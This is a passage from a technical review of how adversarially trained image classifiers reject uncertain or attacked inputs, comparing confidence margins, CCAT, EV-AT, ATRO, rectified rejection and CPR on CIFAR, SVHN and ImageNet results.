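Margins may also help after a mild shift, because if a small change pushes some inputs across the boundary between two classes, the resulting mistakes lie close to that boundary and have small margins. In a simulation with four classes, Liang and colleagues found that the margin worked best when they added small random changes to the inputs. With changes four times as large, the classes were thoroughly mixed and the margin lost its advantage at high coverage.

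They then tested the scores on EVA, an ImageNet network with 88.8% accuracy. The table gives the average selective risk over all coverages (AURC) and over coverages up to 10%, where the system answers only the inputs with the highest confidence scores.

| Test images | All coverages, softmax | All coverages, margin | Up to 10%, softmax | Up to 10%, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.4% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
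| Clean and corrupted | 5.9% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| Clean and unknown classes | 12.6% | 11.7% | 13.1% | 1.0% |
| All three | 6.6% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 0.3% |

The margin removes most of EVA's highly confident mistakes, including those on unknown classes. Liang and colleagues report that margins also did best on three other ImageNet networks. But the margin made little difference for two networks trained on other tasks. On wildlife photographs that included new locations, its AURC was 10.0%, against 10.1% for the softmax score, though it did slightly worse at coverages up to 10% (1.8% against 1.4%). On product reviews that included new reviewers, its AURC was 14.2%, against 14.0% for the softmax score.

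Even with a better score, the designer still has to choose a threshold. Corruption doubles the margin's AURC on EVA, so a threshold set on clean images would still be doubtful on corrupted ones. Liang and colleagues compare the scores directly on the test images and leave the choice of threshold to future work. They also didn't test adversarially trained networks. The 2026 benchmark by Sournac and colleagues covers robust networks on corrupted images, but it uses entropy as the rejection score for the existing methods, so we still don't know whether margins would help those networks.

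### Attacks not used in training

Most adversarial training uses PGD or a close relative, but an attacker may use something else. Grabinski and colleagues compared PGD with Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients. For a few of their networks, they list the area under the error-detection curve, which is the AUROC:

| Network | Clean | PGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, ordinary | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
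| PreActResNet-18, robust | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| PreActResNet-18, robust, improved downsampling | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust, learnable activation | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |

Under PGD, the ordinary networks usually give their mistakes higher confidence scores than their correct answers, so the scores are worse than chance at telling the two apart. The robust networks' scores identify most mistakes. On clean images, the ordinary networks do slightly better, as the paper's average curves over all the CIFAR pairs also show.

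The values for the robust networks under PGD are surprisingly high, since Sournac and colleagues found only about 0.78 for theirs. The procedures may differ. Grabinski and colleagues compare wrong answers on attacked images with correct answers on attacked images and, separately, with correct answers on clean images, but they don't state which comparison these values come from. The second is easier for the robust networks because it leaves out the correct answers whose scores the attack has lowered.

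The paper is also inconsistent about Square. Robust models have the advantage in its results section, but according to its discussion, both kinds of network are equally good at detecting their errors. The captions of its precision-recall curves, which are averaged over the CIFAR models, say the two are "almost equally" able to do so. In the table, all four robust networks do better under Square than the ordinary network of the same architecture, by 0.07 to 0.16. Precision-recall curves depend on accuracy as well as ranking, so they don't compare ranking alone when the two groups differ in accuracy. The evidence therefore suggests that robust models are at least as good as ordinary ones under Square, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

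Robust networks lose most of their relative advantage under Square mainly because ordinary networks perform much better against it than against PGD. The robust networks' confidence scores remain informative. The ranking results therefore don't establish Grabinski and colleagues' conclusion that robust networks overfit to the kind of attack they saw in training.

Square is also a mild test of a reject rule. It stops changing an image once the label flips, when the wrong class is only slightly ahead of the right one and tends to have a low score. A threshold set on clean images would probably reject many of these mistakes, and the main drawback would be lower coverage. An attacker who knew about the rule could keep changing the image until the wrong class scored above the threshold.

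Sournac and colleagues also report results for attacks limited by the total (Euclidean) size of the change instead of the change to each colour value. For IKL-AT, accuracy averaged over clean and attacked images is 81.4%, compared with 69.9% under the usual limit. If these were the same networks, whose clean accuracy averages 84%, the new attack would have lowered their accuracy by only about five points. More likely, the networks were trained on Euclidean attacks, so this result is little evidence of how they handle unfamiliar ones.

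### Changes larger than those used in training

Adversarial training doesn't train a network to resist attacks larger than a set limit. Sournac and colleagues' main test of different attack sizes stops at that limit, 8 colour levels, so it doesn't show what happens under larger attacks.

The two-class formula illustrates what could go wrong. With an attack strength of 0.2 in training, the network gives class A a score of 0.74 when its true probability is 0.9, and the matching threshold is 0.68. Suppose that A is the correct label and a stronger attacker takes away more probability than the network met in training:

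| Probability taken from A | Score of A | Score of B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.26 | Correct, accepted |
| 0.20 (training limit) | 0.54 | 0.46 | Correct, rejected |
| 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.56 | Wrong, rejected |
| 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.71 | Wrong, accepted |

The reject rule catches the mistake only when the attack strength is between 0.24 and 0.42. Above that range, the wrong answer passes the threshold. A slightly stronger attack gives the wrong answer a higher score than the correct answer gets on the clean image, so ranking by score fails too. Raising the threshold enough to stop every such attack would also reject every clean input, because none scores above 0.80 in this model.

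In a real network, how much larger a change must be for this to happen depends on how quickly the network's confidence in the wrong answer grows outside the training limit. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, a method by Stutz and colleagues, is meant to prevent that growth by training the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes on attacked images.

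## Can a model be trained to give attacked inputs a score that can be trusted?

Two training methods target the confidence score directly, with opposite aims. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) teaches a network to lose confidence as an attacker changes an image, so that a threshold rejects the altered image. Evidential adversarial training (EV-AT) teaches the network to produce nearly the same output for the attacked image as for the clean one. CCAT blocks many attacks of types it wasn't trained on, but it also makes it easy for an attacker to push correct answers below the threshold. EV-AT performs better than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, mainly because it makes fewer mistakes, not because its confidence score separates mistakes from correct answers better.

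### Training confidence to fade

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) introduced CCAT. Plain adversarial training teaches a network to give the correct class high confidence everywhere within the attack limit. Stutz and colleagues suspect that the network can't sensibly extend this high confidence to larger changes, which may produce images of other classes. Equal class probabilities are a more reasonable output far from any training image, so a network that already gives them at the limit can keep giving them beyond it.

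CCAT therefore changes the label that the network learns for an attacked image. With K classes, the target is a mixture:

target = λ × (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others) + (1 − λ) × 1/K

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖/ε))^ρ

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the training limit. An unaltered image has λ = 1 and keeps its ordinary label. At the limit, λ is 0 and every class gets the same probability. The exponent ρ sets how fast the target moves from the ordinary label to equal probabilities as the change grows. Stutz and colleagues use ρ = 10, which makes this shift very fast. The table shows the target for ten classes and their limit of 0.03, or about 7.65 colour levels.

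| Largest change to a colour value | Target probability of the correct class |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 0.5 levels | 0.56 |
| 1 level | 0.32 |
| 2 levels | 0.14 |
| 7.65 levels (the limit) | 0.10 |

Half of each training batch consists of clean images with ordinary labels, and the other half consists of attacked images with faded labels. The loss is the usual cross-entropy on both halves:

loss = − Σ over clean images of log f_y(x) − Σ over attacked images of Σ_k target_k × log f_k(x + δ)

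Here, f_k is the probability of class k, and y is the correct class. For each attacked image, the second term is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the target.

The training attack is different too. An ordinary attack lowers the probability of the correct class, which can leave the rest spread over many classes, and a reject rule would catch that. CCAT's attack instead looks for the change that gives some wrong class the highest possible probability:

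maximise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε the largest f_k(x + δ) among the wrong classes k

Stutz and colleagues also prove that fading labels can avoid a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Suppose there are only two possible images, A and B, each from its own class and exactly ε apart, and 80% of the data are A. An attacker can turn each image into the other. If batches are half clean and half attacked, and labels are ordinary, 80% of the examples at B's position are attacked A images, so the network learns to predict A there and gets every B image wrong. With CCAT, those attacked images count equally towards both classes, contributing 0.4 to each. The clean B images add 0.2 to B, so the network gives B a probability of 0.6 and classifies them correctly. However, 0.6 is a low score for a clean image, and a threshold of 0.8 would reject it.

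### The threshold and the attacks used to test it

The designer sets CCAT's threshold using only clean images, so that it accepts 99% of the held-out images that the network classifies correctly. On SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, the threshold is about 0.6.

To test the whole system, Stutz and colleagues attacked the score as well as the label. Their main attack uses the same objective as the training attack, but with up to 1,000 steps instead of 40. It takes a step only if doing so raises the wrong class's probability, and otherwise shortens the step. It starts ten times from random points within the limit and once from the unaltered image. They also ran several attacks that use no gradients, and for each image kept the most confident wrong answer from any attack.

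The table compares CCAT with plain adversarial training on the same half-and-half batches, using figures from the preprint of *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019). Training used only the first kind of attack, and both networks use a threshold set by the 99% rule. The paper measures a robust error that allows for rejection, which is the number of images for which the attacker finds an accepted wrong answer, divided by the number that have at least one accepted version, altered or not.

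| Attack | SVHN, plain | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each colour value changes by up to 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Each colour value changes by up to 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Euclidean size up to 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Sum of absolute changes up to 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| At most 10 positions change | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
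| Any change to a border 3 pixels wide | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |
| Altered random noise (share accepted) | 86.3% | 0.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

Against most of the unfamiliar attacks, CCAT does far better than plain adversarial training. It also rejects all the altered noise images, which belong to no class.

CCAT does much worse against large changes to every colour value on CIFAR-10. When each value can change by up to 0.06, the attacker finds an accepted wrong answer for almost every image, so the low confidence on attacked images does not extend beyond the training limit as intended. Even within that limit, CCAT has a higher error than plain adversarial training, and a network trained with TRADES has an error of only 43.5%. The TRADES network is about ten times as large, which may explain part of its advantage. But TRADES has higher errors than CCAT on the four attacks in the table that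 limit the change in other ways, such as 96.9% when the limit is on the sum of absolute changes.

CCAT's measured errors may also be underestimates. On SVHN, the strongest single attack run produced an error of 23.6% and the next strongest 13.7%, but all the runs together produced 39.1%. For plain adversarial training, one run came close to the combined result (52.1% against 56.0%). Stutz and colleagues conclude that CCAT is harder to attack. The gap between CCAT's single-run and combined errors also suggests that individual runs often miss weaknesses, so more runs or a better search might find more accepted errors.

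On clean images, CCAT loses less accuracy than plain adversarial training. Its error on CIFAR-10 is 10.1% before rejection, compared with 16.6% for plain adversarial training and 8.3% for an ordinary network. Rejection lowers these errors to 6.7%, 15.5% and 7.4%. If each threshold accepts 99% of the correct answers, the odds formula for selective risk implies that CCAT rejects about 37% of its mistakes, plain adversarial training 9% and the ordinary network 13%. On SVHN, all three reject between 28% and 29% of their mistakes, so CCAT's better separation on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to other data.

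CCAT also has the lowest error of the three on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, at 8.5%. This figure covers only accepted images, and the comparison doesn't list the share of images accepted, so CCAT's error may be lower partly because it rejected more images.

### What fading confidence gives up

In the table of targets, a change of one colour level lowers the correct class's target probability to 0.32, below the SVHN threshold of 0.6. A network that matched its targets would therefore reject images that an attacker had barely altered, even though a robust classifier could still label them correctly. Random noise of the same size may not have this effect, because CCAT trains on the changes found by its attack.

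The robust error doesn't count rejections of altered images that the system would have labelled correctly. An image counts as a success if the system accepts the clean version and labels it correctly, and rejects every altered version it would have mislabelled.

An attacker could exploit this by lowering the scores of correct answers instead of raising the scores of wrong ones. Of 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, CCAT misclassifies 101 and accepts about 64 of those mistakes. If the attacker left these 64 alone and pushed all the correct answers below the threshold, every accepted answer would be wrong. The attack might fail on some images, but CCAT trains the network to lower its scores on attacked inputs. The method is therefore better suited to systems where accepted errors are dangerous and rejections do little harm.

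### Evidence and the Dirichlet distribution

Sournac and colleagues propose a method called EV-AT alongside their benchmark. It is meant to keep both the label and the score steady under attack. Its network outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of a single list of probabilities.

This evidence defines a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. An ordinary classifier might output 0.7 for ship and 0.3 for truck. A Dirichlet distribution describes how plausible every such split is. It has one positive parameter α_c for each class, and the density of a list π_1, …, π_C is proportional to

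π_1^(α_1 − 1) × … × π_C^(α_C − 1)

If every α_c is 1, all the exponents are 0 and every list is equally plausible. Larger parameters concentrate the distribution around its mean, which gives class c the probability α_c/S, where S is the sum of the parameters. The variance of any class probability is at most 1/(4(S + 1)), so a large S represents high confidence in the mean probabilities, even if they are equal for all classes.

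EV-AT's network outputs a non-negative evidence vector e and sets α_c = e_c + 1. The mean gives the predicted label, and the method's confidence score is the entropy of the mean:

u = − Σ (α_c/S) × log(α_c/S)

With ten classes, different amounts of evidence give these results:

| Evidence | S | Highest mean probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 8 for ship | 18 | 0.50 | 1.79 |
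| 90 for ship | 100 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 45 for ship, 45 for truck | 100 | 0.46 | 1.08 |

The entropy is high both when there is little evidence and when strong evidence points to two classes. It depends only on the mean, so S has no separate effect on it. With two classes, for example, parameters of 3 and 1 give the same entropy as 30 and 10.

### Keeping clean and attacked outputs alike

EV-AT's loss has two parts. The first applies to clean images and rewards evidence for the correct class y. For a given list π, the correct label has the probability π_y, and averaging this over the Dirichlet distribution gives α_y/S. The loss is therefore

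− log(α_y/S) + a penalty on evidence for wrong classes

The penalty measures how far the distribution is from the one with no evidence, after removing the evidence for the correct class. The paper's list of training settings gives a slightly different loss, which averages −log π_y instead of taking the logarithm of the average. This version also rewards a larger S. The loss is 0.33 with parameters of 3 and 1, and 0.29 with 30 and 10, although both distributions have a mean of 0.75 for the correct class.

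The second part compares the clean parameters with those for an attacked copy of the same image:

total loss = clean loss + β × D(log α, log α_attacked)

D measures the difference between the two sets of logarithms, using the same formula as IKL-AT, and β is 20. The training attack searches for the change that maximizes D, which doesn't require the correct label.

The logarithms matter because equal changes in the raw parameters can have very unequal effects. Suppose the evidence is 90 for ship and 0 for each of the other nine classes, which gives ship a probability of 0.91. Adding 10 to the ship parameter raises that probability only to 0.92, while adding 10 to the truck parameter lowers it to 0.83. On the logarithmic scale, the first change is 0.10 and the second is 2.40, so the loss penalises the harmful change far more.

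Keeping the logarithms close also limits how far the probabilities can move. If no logarithm changes by more than r, S changes by a factor between e^(−r) and e^r, and every mean probability changes by a factor between e^(−2r) and e^(2r). With r = 0.1, a score of 0.60 stays between 0.49 and 0.73. Sournac and colleagues add a bound on the entropy and conclude that an attack can't change the accept-or-reject decision for an image whose score is far enough from the threshold. These bounds apply only if the change in the logarithms is small. Training reduces the change caused by the attack it uses, but a stronger attack might cause a larger one.

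### EV-AT's gain comes mostly from accuracy

On CIFAR-10 with the large network, EV-AT has an accuracy of 71.84% and an AUGRC of 6.52%, averaged over the four kinds of augmentation and over clean and AutoAttack images. The best existing method, TRADES-AWP, has 70.29% and 7.68%. Sournac and colleagues conclude that EV-AT improves robustness without degrading the ranking.

AUGRC depends on both accuracy and ranking, so we can test this claim with the formula that separates them. The table shows the results for EV-AT with basic augmentation, and e is again the error rate.

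| Images | Accuracy | AUGRC | Part from e²/2 | Part from ranking | AUROC, recomputed | AUROC, published | AUROC of plain adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.16% | 2.20% | 0.70% | 1.50% | 0.856 | 0.857 | 0.868 |
| AutoAttack | 55.38% | 10.70% | 9.95% | 0.75% | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 58.67% | 13.62% | 8.54% | 5.08% | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.777 |

On clean images and under AutoAttack, EV-AT's scores separate its mistakes from its correct predictions slightly less well than those of plain adversarial training. With the same AUROC as plain adversarial training, EV-AT would have an AUGRC of about 2.08% on clean images and 10.57% under AutoAttack, both slightly lower than its actual values. All of its advantage over plain adversarial training in these two settings therefore comes from making fewer mistakes.

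Under PGD, EV-AT's confidence scores rank its predictions better, though accuracy still accounts for about six sevenths of its advantage in AUGRC. With the other kinds of augmentation, EV-AT's AUROC under 20-step PGD is also higher, by 1.5 to 9.4 points.

Part of this may depend on which score EV-AT uses. The method section defines the score as the entropy of the mean, but a supplementary test that applies "predictive entropy" to every method changes only EV-AT's values, so the main results seem to use another score for EV-AT. In the supplementary test with Cutout, EV-AT's AUGRC rises from 2.64% to 2.85% on clean images and from 12.77% to 13.14% under PGD with 100 steps. Its AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.81 on clean images, compared with 0.86 for plain adversarial training, and from 0.79 to 0.78 under PGD, which is no better than plain adversarial training. EV-AT still has the lowest average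 AUGRC in this test because of its accuracy.

EV-AT does improve the ranking compared with IKL-AT, though. This comparison is the fairer test of what evidence adds, because the two methods share most of their training settings, including weight perturbation. With basic augmentation, EV-AT has the higher AUROC on clean images (0.857 against 0.814) and under AutoAttack (0.970 against 0.932). On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the published figures with Cutout imply a clean AUROC of about 0.80 for EV-AT and 0.76 for IKL-AT.

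IKL-AT is sometimes a better selective classifier than EV-AT. On CIFAR-100 with the large network and basic augmentation, IKL-AT has higher average accuracy (47.93% against 46.93%) and lower average AUGRC (17.52% against 18.02%). EV-AT ranks its mistakes better there too, but it makes more of them under attack.

### Which parts of EV-AT matter

Sournac and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed or replaced, using the large network on CIFAR-10 with AugMix. The last column averages the results on clean and AutoAttack images.

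| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Clean AUROC | AUROC, AutoAttack | Average AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EV-AT | 86.88% | 56.15% | 0.836 | 0.959 | 6.67% |
| Ordinary loss on clean images | 83.89% | 55.23% | 0.799 | 0.931 | 7.88% |
| No weight perturbation | 86.95% | 49.97% | 0.838 | 0.951 | 8.21% |
| No alignment | 39.25% | 0.96% | 0.675 | 0.906 | 37.67% |
| Aligns raw parameters | 81.70% | 52.95% | 0.705 | 0.865 | 10.26% |
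| Aligns mean probabilities | 91.66% | 37.63% | 0.884 | 0.993 | 10.43% |
| Squared distance as D | 84.73% | 54.89% | 0.809 | 0.941 | 7.64% |
| Standard KL divergence as D | 85.67% | 55.54% | 0.786 | 0.933 | 7.60% |
| Ordinary training attack | 87.62% | 54.89% | 0.869 | 0.984 | 6.38% |

The evidence-based loss on clean images improves both accuracy and ranking. Aligning logarithms is also clearly better than aligning raw parameters, which gives an AUROC 13 points lower on clean images. Aligning the mean probabilities gives the best ranking in the table, but its AUGRC is high because the network misclassifies 62% of the images under AutoAttack. Aligning logarithms improves on this by making the network more robust, though its ranking is somewhat worse.

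Weight perturbation, which EV-AT borrows from earlier work, accounts for much of the result. Without it, EV-AT's average AUGRC is 8.21%, slightly worse than the 7.93% for plain adversarial training with the same augmentation.

The results for the version without alignment are hard to interpret. It has no defence against attacked images, so its accuracy under AutoAttack should be near zero. A network trained only on clean images normally gets about 95% of CIFAR-10 right, but this one gets 39%. Something else in the training must have gone wrong, perhaps because the settings suit only the full method.

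The attack designed for EV-AT doesn't improve the ranking either. Training EV-AT with an ordinary attack on the label instead gives a higher AUROC, on clean images and under AutoAttack, and the lowest AUGRC in the table. This version also ranks better than plain adversarial training with AugMix, which has a clean AUROC of 0.846. The published method loses that advantage in exchange for 1.3 points of accuracy under AutoAttack.

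### Alignment also preserves confident mistakes

Sournac and colleagues want attacked inputs to get higher uncertainty when they cause errors. The alignment loss doesn't require this because, like the penalty in TRADES, it applies whether or not the prediction is right.

Limiting an attack to slight changes in the network's probabilities is useful for images that the network classifies correctly. If the clean score is 0.9, the label can't flip. If the image is borderline, the label may flip, but the wrong class will be only slightly ahead and will have a low score.

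Images that the network gets wrong before any attack remain a problem. They make up 12% of the clean test images with basic augmentation. Suppose the network labels a ship as a truck with a score of 0.9. Perfect alignment keeps the score at 0.9 on every altered copy, so the mistake passes a threshold of 0.8 each time. Alignment can stop an attacker from raising a wrong answer's score from 0.5 to 0.9, but it can't lower a score that was too high before the attack. At best, it preserves the network's ranking of clean images by score.

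CCAT instead pushes the altered copies of the same ship towards equal probabilities, so the threshold may reject them. But the threshold may also accept the clean image, which the model confidently misclassifies. Neither method has a term that specifically lowers the score of a mistake on a clean image.

### Attacks on EV-AT's score

Sournac and colleagues report AutoAttack and PGD results for EV-AT from the benchmark, but no attack that targets its entropy score. The attack used in training comes closer because it changes the parameters that determine the entropy, though it maximizes the overall change rather than the damage to the reject rule.

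A suitable test would be an attack on the ranking like Galil and El-Yaniv's. EV-AT might withstand it better than other robust models, since its training directly limits changes in the output. For now, the PGD result with basic augmentation gives only an upper limit of about 0.79 on the AUROC against an attacker who can do at least as much damage.

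## Does a reject rule built for attacks do better than a plain threshold?

CCAT and EV-AT change how a network produces its confidence score, but the system still compares that score with an ordinary threshold. Three other methods design the reject rule itself to handle attacks. Two of them, ATRO and rectified rejection, have shown no clear advantage over an adversarially trained network with a plain threshold. The third, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), does better because it runs a small attack of its own on every input. Its advantage depends on how heavily rejecting an altered input is penalized, which many earlier tests ignored.

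### What a plain threshold achieves

According to *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (2017), rejecting low-confidence inputs makes adversarially trained networks significantly harder to attack but has no effect on ordinary ones. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found the same contrast in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, when they attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD and set the threshold to reject at most 5% of the correct answers. Rejection left an ordinary network's accuracy near zero (0.22% before, 0.18% after) but raised a robust network's accuracy from 53.6% to 57.2%. By the odds formula, this increase means that the threshold rejected about 18% of the robust network's mistakes.

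That attack targeted only the label. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, also used an attack that makes the wrong answer as confident as possible. As in the tests of CCAT, the system had to accept the clean image and label it correctly, but rejecting an altered version did not count as an error. This measure is called "robust accuracy with free rejection" below. With changes of up to 8 colour levels, an adversarially trained network scored 47.6% without a reject rule and 50.0% with a plain threshold. A rule built for attacks is worth using only if it scores above 50.0%.

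### ATRO: training the classifier and the reject rule together

ATRO stands for "adversarial training with a rejection option". Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, train two functions at once, a classifier f and a rejection function r. In the main version there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The sign of f(x) gives the label, and the system answers only if r(x) is positive. The losses are those of Chow's rule, with c (between 0 and ½) as the loss of a rejection. Training looks for the pair with the smallest worst-case loss:

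minimise over f and r the average over (x, y) of ( maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f, r; x + δ, y) )

The attacker can therefore cause a loss of 1 by getting a wrong answer accepted, or a loss of c by getting the input rejected. Because r is a separate function, it can reject inputs that no threshold on the size of f would reject.

This loss jumps between fixed values and gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so Kato and colleagues replace it with an upper bound:

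max( 1 + (α/2)(r − y f), c(1 − βr), 0 )

Here α and β are positive constants. With α = 2, β = 1 and c = 0.3, the bound for a wrong prediction with y f = −1 is 3 if the system accepts with r = 1 and about 0.7 if it rejects with r = −1.3. For a correct prediction with y f = 2, and with the same two values of r, the bound is 0 if the system accepts and about 0.7 if it rejects. Training therefore pushes r down on mistakes and up on correct answers.

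For linear models, the worst case has an exact formula, so Kato and colleagues could train without an approximate attack. On the small "australian" dataset, they trained against changes of up to 0.001 per feature and tested with changes of up to 0.01. Adversarial training without rejection had an error of 0.237. ATRO with c = 0.2 had an error of 0.131 and rejected 15.1% of the inputs.

The "error" in these tests seems to include a penalty of 0.2 for each rejection. On another dataset, cod-rna, ATRO's rejection rate is 0.397, and multiplying that by 0.2 gives its listed error of 0.079. On the australian data, rejections would then account for 0.030 of the 0.131, and mistakes on accepted inputs for 0.101, which is still less than half the error of adversarial training alone. But with changes of up to 0.1, the attack fooled both functions. ATRO rejected nothing, and its error rose to 0.553,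 the same as for the other methods.

The CIFAR-10 task was only to decide whether an image showed an aeroplane. Under PGD with changes of up to 4 levels, the error was 26.7% for an ordinary network with a rejection function and 11.3% for ATRO. If the test set had its usual proportions, one image in ten showed an aeroplane, so always answering "not an aeroplane" would give an error of 10% under any attack. Kato and colleagues didn't compare ATRO with an adversarially trained network that has a plain threshold, and their description of the image attacks doesn't mention targeting the rejection function.

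Pang and colleagues later made the missing comparison with all ten classes. Under PGD with changes of up to 8 levels, and with a threshold that rejects at most 5% of correct answers, 36.0% of ATRO's accepted answers were right, compared with 57.3% for plain adversarial training with a confidence threshold. ATRO was also worse on clean images (73.4% against 86.5%). Part of the gap may come from the extension to ten classes, for which Kato and colleagues suggested approaches but gave no explicit algorithm.

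### Rectified rejection: predicting the probability of the true class

Pang and colleagues start from the probability the network gives to the *true* class, which they call true confidence. It equals confidence, the probability of the predicted class, when the prediction is correct. If the network makes a mistake with confidence 0.8, true confidence is at most 0.2. In the PGD test of the robust network described above, a threshold on true confidence would have raised the accuracy of accepted answers to 88.8% instead of 57.2%.

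Nobody can compute true confidence in use, because it requires the correct label. The network therefore learns to estimate it. A small extra component outputs a number A between 0 and 1, which multiplies the confidence p to give the rectified confidence:

R = p × A

With t for the true confidence, the ideal A is t/p. This is 1 for a correct prediction and less than 1 for a mistake. Training minimises the usual loss on attacked images plus a term that draws R towards t:

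loss = classification loss − λ × ( t log R + (1 − t) log(1 − R) )

Pang and colleagues set λ to 1. The extra component reuses the classifier's internal features, so it adds only about 1% to the training time.

They prove that confidence and rectified confidence together can separate mistakes from correct answers. Let ξ be a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Suppose that one prediction is correct and another is wrong, and that two conditions hold for both:

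- The confidence p is above 1/(2 − ξ).
- A differs from its ideal value by at most ξ/2.

Then R is above ½ for the correct prediction and below ½ for the wrong one.

**The correct prediction.** The ideal A is 1, so the actual A is at least 1 − ξ/2, or (2 − ξ)/2. Therefore

R = p × A > 1/(2 − ξ) × (2 − ξ)/2 = ½

**The wrong prediction.** The predicted class already has probability p, so the true class has at most the rest, and t ≤ 1 − p. The ideal A is t/p, so the actual A is at most t/p + ξ/2. Multiplying by p gives

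R ≤ t + pξ/2 ≤ 1 − p(1 − ξ/2) < 1 − ½ = ½

The last step uses the first condition again, which makes p(1 − ξ/2) more than ½. The theorem also holds when the error in A is a ratio, with A between (2 − ξ)/2 and 2/(2 − ξ) times its ideal value. The argument for the correct prediction is the same. For the wrong prediction, R is below 2(1 − ξ)/(2 − ξ)², which is at most ½ because (2 − ξ)² equals 4(1 − ξ) + ξ².

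For example, let ξ be 0.4, so that confidence must be above 0.625 and A may be off by 0.2. Two predictions both have a confidence of 0.8, and no plain threshold can tell them apart:

| Prediction | Confidence | True confidence | Ideal A | Possible A | Rectified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.64 to 0.80 |
| Wrong | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0 to 0.325 | 0 to 0.26 |

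A threshold of ½ on the rectified confidence accepts the first prediction and rejects the second.

The theorem's result follows almost entirely from its condition on A. When p is above 1/(2 − ξ), the ideal A is 1 for a correct prediction and below 1 − ξ for a mistake. These targets are more than ξ apart, so an estimate within ξ/2 of its target is enough to tell a correct prediction from a mistake. The theorem doesn't guarantee that A will be this accurate on attacked images. If an attacker finds an altered image that raises A to 0.9 for the wrong prediction in the table, the rectified confidence is 0.72 and the system accepts the prediction.

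Pang and colleagues acknowledge that checking the condition in practice requires the true label, and that only about half of the attacked images in one of their tests satisfied it. They used rectified confidence alone as the score when comparing their method with others.

### Rectified rejection gains little over a plain threshold

The next table compares the two scores on CIFAR-10 after plain adversarial training. It gives the accuracy of accepted answers when the threshold rejects at most 5% of the correct ones. The attack is PGD with 100 steps and targets only the label.

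| Images | Plain confidence | Rectified rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| Changes of up to 8 levels | 57.3% | 58.2% |
| Changes of up to 16 levels | 34.8% | 35.3% |
| Limit on Euclidean size | 69.1% | 70.2% |

These gains of about one point or less could easily come from differences between training runs. Elsewhere in the paper, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture and a plain threshold has a clean accuracy of 87.4%, higher than the figure for rectified rejection here.

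The rectified score may not be responsible for the gain. One test includes a variant that appears to keep the network trained for rectified rejection but use its ordinary confidence as the score. Under a ten-step PGD attack, this variant's accepted answers are right 58.5% of the time, against 58.4% with the rectified score. If this reading is correct, the extra training term slightly improves the network, and the rectified score adds nothing.

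Pang and colleagues also designed attacks to fool the classifier and the rejection score together. They used five attack objectives, each with 500 steps and ten restarts, and report that rectified rejection still did better than the baselines. In another test, the attacker searched for the smallest change that produced a wrong answer with a score above the training set's median. That change was 38.6 colour levels for rectified rejection and 30.5 for an adversarially trained SelectiveNet, but the test didn't include a plain threshold.

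Chen and colleagues retested rectified rejection with attacks on its rectified score. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy with free rejection was 48.8%, compared with 50.0% for the plain threshold. On SVHN, the figures were 44.8% and 46.1%. They attacked only 1,000 images per dataset and trained each network once, so these gaps are too small to show that rectified rejection is worse. But the results do suggest that its small advantage disappears when the attack targets the score.

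### CPR: attacking each input before answering

CPR needs no new training. It takes a robust network, trained with plain adversarial training or TRADES, and checks each prediction in three steps:

1. The network predicts a label for the input.
2. PGD searches a small region around the input for a change that makes this label less likely.
3. If the label flips, the system rejects the input. Otherwise it gives the original answer.

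The search uses the predicted label, so the system doesn't need the correct one. On CIFAR-10, the search takes ten steps and may change each colour value by up to 1.4 levels. Chen and colleagues chose this limit so that the system rejects about 5% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly.

In effect, CPR rejects inputs that lie close to the boundary between two classes. Suppose an attacker can change each colour value by 8 levels. Without CPR, the attacker only has to move an image just across the boundary. With CPR, the altered image must be more than 1.4 levels beyond the boundary, or the check will flip its label back. That leaves the attacker only 6.6 levels to reach the boundary. An image 5 levels away is still vulnerable, but one 7 levels away is not, because the system rejects any altered version that crosses.

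CPR also gives the attacker a new opportunity to force the rejection of images that the network would still label correctly. An image 7 levels from the boundary needs a change of only 5.6 levels to enter the zone where the system rejects everything.

### The cost of rejecting a slightly altered input

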